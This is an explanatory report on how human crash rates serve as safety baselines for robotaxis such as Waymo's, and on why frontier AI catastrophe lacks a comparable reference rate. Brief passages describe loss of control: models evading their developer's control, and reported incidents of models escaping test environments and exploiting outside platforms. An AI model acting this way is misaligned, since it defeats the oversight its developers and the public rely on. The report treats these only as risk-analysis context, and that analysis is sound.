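# Human driver baselines and the missing reference rate for frontier AI catastrophe

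## What a reference rate is and what it is used for

A reference rate is a measured frequency of harm per unit of activity, against which people compare a new technology. For human driving in the United States, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses federal figures to calculate a rate of roughly 2.1 crashes per million miles, based on about 6.7 million police-recorded crashes and about 3.2 trillion miles driven each year. A regulator can therefore ask a robotaxi company whether its driverless cars crash less often than people do. The company and its critics may disagree about which roads and crashes to count, but the human crash rate can be measured.

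The developer of a frontier model cannot give such an answer about catastrophe. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and people fear that one could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no observed frequency to cite. For some of the feared events, there is also no older activity that did the same job at a known risk, as human driving did before self-driving cars.

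*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk analysis, argues that the difficulty begins even before any counting starts. In fields such as medicine and workplace safety, people often know what could go wrong and where to look for it, but analysts of frontier AI must consider events that have no precedent, including some that nobody has yet imagined.

### Risk, rate, exposure, incumbent and threshold

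*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Driving shows why both matter. The United States had about 6.76 million crashes and 36,096 road deaths in 2019, or one death for roughly every 187 crashes. If a fleet avoided only minor crashes, such as scraped bumpers, it could halve its crashes without preventing any deaths.

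A rate is a count of harmful events divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity the count covers, measured in units such as miles, hours or reactor-years. For example, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver behind the wheel) by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Without that figure, a list of Waymo's crashes would be nearly useless for comparison.

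A rate can also fall while the harm grows. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had about 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024, and about 5.4 in 2025. Over the same period the miles driven rose by a factor of about 3.3, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. (It would be a mistake to set that 5.4 beside the human 2.1, since police never hear of many minor bumps. On police-reported crashes, one comparison that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises put Waymo's rate 55% below the human one.)

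The incumbent is the existing way of doing the same job, whose risk society already lives with. For a robotaxi, it is the human driver. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to frame safety principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads will be safer than they would otherwise have been. The second requirement uses the whole traffic system as the baseline, rather than a driver.

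A risk threshold, which some writers call a quantified tolerance, is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. An example would be a rule that no robotaxi fleet may exceed 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collect several. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues could find no frontier AI company that appeared to use a clear risk threshold.

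### The two jobs of a baseline

The human crash rate has two uses in automated driving, which are easy to mistake for one because both rely on the same statistics.

One use of a reference rate is to put a number on tolerable risk. Society tolerates human driving at about its present level of danger, so it seems hard to object to a machine that does the same driving no more dangerously. In European transport regulation, this idea is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as a requirement that new systems introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

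A weakness in this reasoning is that people can tolerate a risk without approving of it. The British government wants to reduce the present risk, with 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035, according to its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought that matching even a careful and competent human driver was too low a standard for a machine. Still, the existing rate gives people a starting point for discussing what to require, such as half that rate or a tenth of it.

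A reference rate also supplies the units and counted events needed to show that a system meets the limit. Crashes per million miles is a usable limit because police forces, insurers and operators already record crashes and miles for both people and machines. In standard risk management, an organisation first estimates the level of risk (risk analysis), then compares the estimate with a limit fixed beforehand (risk evaluation). If the estimate is too high, it adds safety measures and repeats the process. The human crash rate provides the limit for the evaluation, and the practice of recording crashes and miles provides the evidence for the analysis.

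A safety standard can be set without a measured rate, as in Britain's rules for automated vehicles. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. National crash statistics come closest to describing the average driver. The government has instead proposed the careful and competent driver, whom it regards as better than average because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. That standard has no corresponding crash rate. Participants in the government's public workshops tended to describe such a driver by behaviour rather than statistics, and the draft principles do the same, with headings such as vehicle control, hazard anticipation and obedience to traffic rules.

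An examiner can test behaviour of that kind before a vehicle goes on sale. The government says openly that it is relying on an inference that good behaviour in the test will lead to fewer crashes. Britain's standard doesn't set a number, but ministers must assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year, and crashes are common enough that counting them can later show whether the inference was sound.

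In aviation the situation is nearly the reverse. The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is definite, but a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. A manufacturer can't show that a new design meets the limit by flying it, so it has to calculate the rate from what it knows about how parts fail. The fleet's service record can only support or contradict that calculation afterwards.

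Anybody can set a limit on acceptable risk from frontier AI by decree. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. A government could declare that 0.01% is the most it will allow, but it would have no record of events from which to tell whether a given model was above or below that limit. It would also have no obvious unit of exposure. A robotaxi's risk builds up by the mile, whereas a model's might build up with each conversation or each month on the market, or might arrive all at once when somebody steals a copy.

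### What counts as a frontier AI catastrophe

California has put figures on the word. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also limits the ways in which the harm may come about. The model must have done at least one of these things:

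- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with road deaths, which averaged about 99 a day in the United States in 2019. But road deaths happen a few at a time, in thousands of unconnected events, which is also why statisticians can calculate a stable rate for them. The definition also has no upper limit, so it covers both an incident with 51 serious injuries and a pandemic that kills millions. A single probability for "catastrophe" would not distinguish between them. Regulators who limit deaths in other industries usually avoid this problem by setting several limits, each pairing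 a likelihood with a severity.

SB 53 specifies the severity of harm in people and dollars but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material", so it defines the harm without setting a risk threshold. The law leaves large developers to set their own thresholds, in a framework they publish, for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

One of its exclusions implies a baseline. A risk does not count if it comes from information that a model outputs but that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. The baseline is what people could learn from sources such as libraries and search engines if the model had not provided the information.

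In its findings, the legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main scenarios. A model might give someone without the expertise enough help to make and release a pathogen. A cyberattack might target a power grid or a hospital network. The statute covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but a criminal who directs a model step by step could do as much damage. The ordinary meaning of "frontier AI catastrophe" includes that case too.

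Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. People tried to make biological weapons and broke into computer networks long before language models existed, so those two scenarios have some history without AI, even if it is thin. But for loss of control, Ziosi and colleagues cite the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to any estimate.

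New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for state-set "baseline standards", independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. "Baseline" here means a minimum requirement, not a measured rate. The same announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and warns of worse if oversight does not keep up. These lesser incidents can be counted, but inferring the frequency of a catastrophe from them requires a separate argument.

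### Targets that do without counted accidents

A regulator who lacks an accident record can still set a target, in either of two ways.

A model-based target limits the probability of harm calculated from a risk model. A risk model maps the steps from a source of danger to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. To show that a system meets the target, its developer has to defend the calculation, as the aircraft manufacturer does with its figure of one in a billion.

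A hazard-based target sets a limit on a dangerous property or a missing safeguard. It does not require an estimate of how often harm would follow, just as a drink-driving limit applies even to a driver who gets home safely. The most common such target for frontier AI is the capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Developers have so far defined these thresholds largely in qualitative terms such as "meaningful uplift", according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

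A robotaxi regulator can use both kinds of target and check them against crash statistics afterwards. Frontier AI has no equivalent statistics, so researchers and regulators have proposed substitutes: the world as it would be without the model, tolerances borrowed from aviation or nuclear power, calculated probabilities, near misses, and limits on capability. The open questions are which of the two jobs each substitute can do, and whether any combination would let a government name a tolerable probability of catastrophe and find out whether a model exceeds it.

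## How human crash rates are measured and compared with automated driving

Analysts have to construct the human crash rate for the streets a robotaxi company uses from crash reports and traffic estimates, then adjust it to match the places, roads and vehicles of the automated fleet. The result, called a human benchmark, depends heavily on their methods. For San Francisco, Waymo publishes a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the human rate there at 1.27. That study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Both Waymo and the study conclude that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but their human crash rates for the same city differ by a factor of five.

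### Choosing and counting crashes

The analyst has to decide which crashes to count. Police-reported crashes are numerous, so their rate becomes stable after fairly few miles, but the reporting rules vary. In the IIHS study, the damage threshold for reporting a crash was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. Counting only injury crashes excludes most minor scrapes, although an injury can be as slight as a sore neck. Airbag deployment is a clearer criterion because it doesn't come in degrees. Crashes that cause serious injury or death matter most, but they are also the rarest.

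For automated vehicles, American analysts use the reports that operators must file under a Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA introduced the order in 2021, mainly to find defects, and until June 2025 it required reports of almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues examined 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found only 977 separate incidents, because operators had filed updates and contractors had filed duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, was not a crash, or occurred while a person was driving. That left 736 incidents across all operators.

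Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. The human rate of roughly 2.1 per million miles counts crashes, and a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. An operator's record lists each of the company's own vehicles that crashed. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car, it has had one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi appears twice as dangerous, although it and the two people all crashed after driving 100 miles. Waymo avoids this mismatch by counting crashed vehicles for both humans and automated vehicles, which raises the 2022 US human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

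### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and most crashes that damage only property go unreported to the police. (Waymo's safety page puts the unreported share of property-damage crashes at 60% in one passage and 69.7% in another, citing the same NHTSA research for both.) A robotaxi's sensors, by contrast, register small bumps, and its operator is legally required to report them.

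In the IIHS data, the comparison depends heavily on how these crashes are treated. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. On those figures, Waymo's crash rate is 83% higher than the human rate.

Under NHTSA's correction, which treats 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes as unreported to police, the human rate rises to about 8.3, and Waymo's is 10% lower. If the unreported share of property-damage crashes is 69.7% instead, the human rate is about 10.2 and Waymo's is 27% lower.

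Teoh and colleagues left the human crash count unchanged but reduced Waymo's to the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They judged this by reading each incident's narrative. Even with doubtful cases included, only 64 of the 372 incidents qualified. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate is 68% below the human rate.

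| Treatment of minor crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| Human rate raised, 60% of property-damage crashes unreported | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10% lower |
| Human rate raised, 69.7% unreported | 7.4 | 10.2 | 27% lower |
| Waymo incidents limited to those a reasonable person would report | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |

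The uncorrected comparison is unfair to Waymo. In 41% of the reported collisions for which Waymo estimates the impact, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. But NHTSA's correction assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor collisions that operators do report. The 68% figure also depends on how three reviewers read short accounts that operators wrote and partly redacted. The federal records give their judgements some support, since they mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents the reviewers considered reportable and in 16% of the others.

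The correction matters less for injury crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, 3.77 per million miles, includes the 32% adjustment. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Nobody has an estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes, so Waymo leaves that benchmark uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

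### Miles, roads and places

Crash rates per mile also depend on mileage, which is uncertain too. The federal order does not require operators to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it for a comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the other operators' federal reports are still useful for monitoring incidents.

Human mileage comes from government traffic estimates. The estimate for Phoenix, excluding freeways, fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024. Teoh and colleagues think the drop may reflect a data error or a change in state reporting. The number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Their tests suggest that such anomalies did not alter the overall result, but to a regulator who looked only at Phoenix, human drivers would have appeared to get much worse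 in 2024.

Robotaxi companies also choose where to operate, and a fleet that avoids snow and freeways should crash less than the national average. Researchers therefore exclude freeways from the human figures and use crashes from the same areas. Waymo also limits the human figures to passenger vehicles and weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People generally crash more in dense districts, so a fleet that does more of its driving there is compared with a higher human crash rate.

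The IIHS method is coarser. It counts the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, as San Francisco, although Waymo's service at the time stayed roughly within the city. This probably explains much of the gap between the human injury rates of 1.27 from IIHS and 6.71 from Waymo. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains some of it, but without that correction Waymo's human rate would still be about 4.6. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but by different amounts. Waymo has had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its own benchmark, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer, based on just five Waymo crashes.

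Some mismatches remain because the mileage data are too coarse to correct for them. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human ones. This suggests the two groups drove on rather different streets, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for each speed limit without knowing how many miles each group drove at that limit. People also crash more per mile late at night, but the traffic figures Waymo uses are annual averages, so they can't be used to adjust for time of day.

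### Average drivers and careful ones

The usual benchmark covers all drivers, including the drunk and distracted ones that Britain's legal standard excludes. Streetsblog (2026), reporting the IIHS results, called the human safety bar "way too low".

Robotaxis are hard to compare with sober, attentive drivers because those drivers' mileage is unknown. Police often record whether a driver who crashed had been drinking, but no traffic survey records how many miles people drive drunk or sober, so neither group's crash rate is easy to calculate for a particular city. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, mainly to test how its software avoids collisions. It has not turned that model into a crash rate, because real drivers are only sometimes in that state and nobody counts the miles they drive in it.

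Defenders of the average-driver benchmark reply that it suits a different question, whether robotaxis make the roads safer than they are now. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and they warn that beating the human rate does not by itself make a fleet safe. Careful drivers would also have to crash less than a third as often as the population as a whole to match Waymo's 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Perhaps some do, but researchers cannot identify them from the existing data.

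### Results for Waymo

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, is the most detailed published analysis. It covered 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with any reported injury, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%, and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any category, though a real difference could easily go unnoticed in a category with few crashes.

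Waymo updates the comparison on a public data hub, which now covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

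Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused an injury, 48% fewer than the roughly 169 expected at human rates. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at human rates.

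The reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, counted liability claims, in which somebody else seeks payment for damage or injury, instead of using police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, 88% and 92% below the rates for human-driven vehicles in the same regions. Compared with only newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's rates were still 86% and 90% lower. Better vehicles seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage.

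A liability claim depends on who seems responsible as well as what happened. If another driver runs into a stationary robotaxi, the crash appears in Waymo's hub data but may never lead to a claim against Waymo. The 92% reduction also reflects only two injury claims, and a third would have lowered it to about 88%.

An obvious objection to all these results is that Waymo produced them or helped to. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from federal filings, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that academic journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study answers the objection better, because it calculated its own human crash rate and assessed the crashes one by one. Its 68% reduction has a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, although Streetsblog cautions that the San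 Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

The smaller categories in the IIHS study don't support firm conclusions. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The hub's much larger mileage makes its 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes detectable.

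Even the IIHS researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash narratives. They had also worked with Waymo employees on a checklist of good practice for such studies, so the two groups share some assumptions. Operators can also leave important facts out of their reports. Cruise, another robotaxi company, entered into a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

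### Comparing the mix of crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. Jang used a language model to sort the narratives in the federal reports into the categories that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The collection contains 2,450 incidents, 828 of them from 2021–2024, the years for which there are human data.

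Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of all crashes among driverless vehicles than among human drivers. The ratio of the two shares was between 0.23 and 0.46, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes it was between 0.19 and 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, a driverless vehicle ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. This fits the modest 48% reduction in rear-end injuries reported on Waymo's hub, since software can do more to avoid hitting the car in front than to avoid being hit from behind.

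These proportions cannot show whether automated vehicles crash less. A fleet could crash twice as often as human drivers and still have only a small share of its crashes involve a single vehicle. Jang also could not independently check how accurately the model had identified turn-across-path crashes. Under one weighting of the human data, Jang could not rule out that coding errors had produced that difference.

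The same work identifies problems in the federal data that affect other studies. Towing, for instance, usually suggests a serious crash, but operators also tow robotaxis that cannot resume driving themselves after a minor collision. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's was. Operators' wording can also obscure which party struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking party in 26 crashes, but the language model, working from the operators' accounts, identified only seven of them.

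Empty cars complicate the injury comparison, because about half of the driverless crashes happened with nobody on board to be hurt. Among the crashes that Jang classed as severe enough to compare, about 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. For occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%. By Jang's estimate, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and its reductions in airbag crashes are about as large as those in injuries. An empty car that injures nobody also benefits the public, though Teoh and colleagues note that this benefit could disappear if robotaxis add enough traffic to the roads.

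### Results for other fleets and new software

Waymo's record is not evidence that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used human Uber drivers as its baseline, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. The IIHS researchers later identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were at least possibly reportable to police, but they limited their rate comparison to Waymo because it was the company that published its mileage.

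A good record in one city also doesn't automatically carry over to another. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give Waymo's record in a particular city, as opposed to its average across cities. The weights for the four cities ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the city's own record is enough. Software updates raise a similar problem, since every release could change how the cars drive. Waymo combines all its releases in one total, so the 271.3 million miles include driving by versions no longer in use. It does this because smaller samples would make differences harder to detect, and it relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is ready.

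### Why deaths are harder to compare

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that deaths fell by a further 2.5% in the first half of 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the rate for those six months as 1.02, while *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), gives 1.12. The count depends on how a traffic death is defined. The NSC includes deaths up to a year after a crash and deaths off public roads, whereas NHTSA includes only deaths on public roads within 30 days of a crash.

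The national rate counts people killed on all kinds of roads. A better comparison for a robotaxi fleet is the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets, which was about 2.2 per 100 million miles in the IIHS data. At that rate, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over the study's 50 million Waymo miles, and none occurred. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so the result was very weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles were safer.

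At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet that had two would look two-thirds safer than human drivers, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Differences in injury crashes are much easier to detect, because human drivers would have roughly 1,000 of them over the same distance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described 6.1 million miles as enough to detect moderate to large differences in the mildest kinds of collision.

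Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately, and combines them with serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes in this combined category, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark. If serious injuries were counted alone, a technology that turned some of them into deaths would appear to reduce harm, and combining the two avoids this. But serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths, so the 95% reduction mostly reflects injuries, and deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion.

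Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. All of these crashes involved human drivers, so the simulations can't measure how often the software would kill someone through a mistake that a person would not make.

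## How a human crash rate becomes a safety target, and what it takes to show it is met

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical conditions for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In a footnote, it suggests 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation as an example of a possible criterion for allowing these systems onto the market. That is one death in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous driving by a single vehicle.

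### The European figure

The footnote belongs to point 7.1.1 of the regulation's second annex, which lets the manufacturer choose the target. The manufacturer first defines acceptance criteria, meaning the level of risk it considers low enough, and from these derives validation targets, the results its tests must reach. It must take into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology, but only "where available". An approval authority then examines the manufacturer's argument and runs spot checks and tests. Once the authority accepts the argument, the remaining risk is legally considered acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, though the manufacturer stays responsible for safety after that.

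The 10<sup>-7</sup> figure comes from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) describe it as just one example of how to use such data. They expect a manufacturer to find a human-driven service that resembles its own, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle. The manufacturer may count deaths per hour, per kilometre or per trip, and may use expert judgement if no truly comparable data exist. It could therefore argue for a less strict figure than 10<sup>-7</sup> if it could show that its vehicles would be no more dangerous than the comparable service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the footnote.

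American statistics count deaths per mile, so comparing them with the European figure requires an average speed. Take 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the American rate for 2025, and assume 30 mph:

1.2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour

By this calculation, American traffic kills people at 3.6 times the rate in the footnote, or 3.3 times using the actual 2025 rate of 1.10.

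These figures are too rough to show that European roads are more than three times as safe. The ratio depends on the assumed speed, and would be 1.8 at 15 mph and 7.2 at 60 mph. The American total also includes motorcyclists, whom the footnote's list of vehicles leaves out. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, puts motorcycle deaths at about 23 per 100 million miles, some 20 times the overall rate. The European figure also looks rounded. If the Commission rounded to the nearest power of ten, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, and a rate at the top of that range would remove most of the gap.

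A limit per hour is also more lenient towards slow vehicles. At 30 mph, 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour allows one death in 300 million miles. At 9 mph it allows one in 90 million miles, so a business park shuttle travelling at that speed could meet the European limit with about the same death rate per mile as the American average.

Another problem, according to Ciuffo and colleagues, is that aggregate accident data do not separate competent and careful drivers from everybody else. They warn that data on fatal accidents are especially biased because the people involved are not typical of careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate with a more ambitious threshold, but don't say how much more ambitious.

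American figures allow a rough guess at a careful driver's death rate. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if these never overlapped and all of those crashes disappeared, 46.5% of fatal crashes would remain, and the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, would fall to about 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because a sober driver can still be killed by a drunk one, or lower, because a careful driver also doesn't speed. But the estimate suggests that using a careful driver as the baseline instead of the average one might tighten the target by a factor of about two, and probably not ten.

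### Standards that name a driver

The newest international rules contain no such figure. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two instruments that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation can also be used in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

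Neither instrument is automatically binding on the countries that voted for it. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still lists Regulation No. 185 as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the outcome will not be known until the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own procedures, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. The American law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

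To satisfy the rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road. The draft that Sidley analysed contained general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative ones. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

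It is hard to compare a machine with a driver who has no crash record. In February 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define the baseline or specify how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that often disagrees with carmakers, made nearly the same complaint. It considers the human driver a sound general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance wants measurable tests that fit the American system of self-certification, while Consumer Reports also wants somebody independent to check the manufacturer's safety case.

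Proposed guidance on the UN rules would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment that describes this driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. They could model a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine several approaches, and the guidance would not presume any of these to be better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by comparing their vehicles with different drivers.

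Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard but gives no crash rate for them. The standard does at least prevent a company from defending a system on the grounds that it is safer than a drunk driver.

### Where the human baseline stops

Besides the comparison with a driver, the UN rules require a system to be free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) presents the two requirements together as a central principle of the draft. The British Act has a similar test that doesn't depend on that phrase. A vehicle must be able to travel to "an acceptably safe standard", which ministers judge with particular regard to the safety principles, including the standard of a careful and competent driver.

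A fleet can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose it crashes half as often as careful drivers do but regularly fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. It would pass the overall comparison, but a regulator could reasonably refuse to let it keep operating. Consumer Reports notes that "unreasonable risk" is already the statutory standard for vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA applies that standard mainly through its powers over defects and non-compliance, and a defect can pose an unreasonable risk even in a car that is safer than average.

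EU law makes the human baseline part of the definition of unreasonable risk. Regulation 2022/1426 defines such risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. A fleet that is more dangerous than its human-driven counterpart therefore fails automatically, but the authority still has to decide whether the manufacturer chose the right counterpart and whether its evidence is good enough.

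Public opinion might also push a regulator to set a target stricter than the human baseline. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for traditional ones, and 3% thought they should be less strict.

### The rule of three

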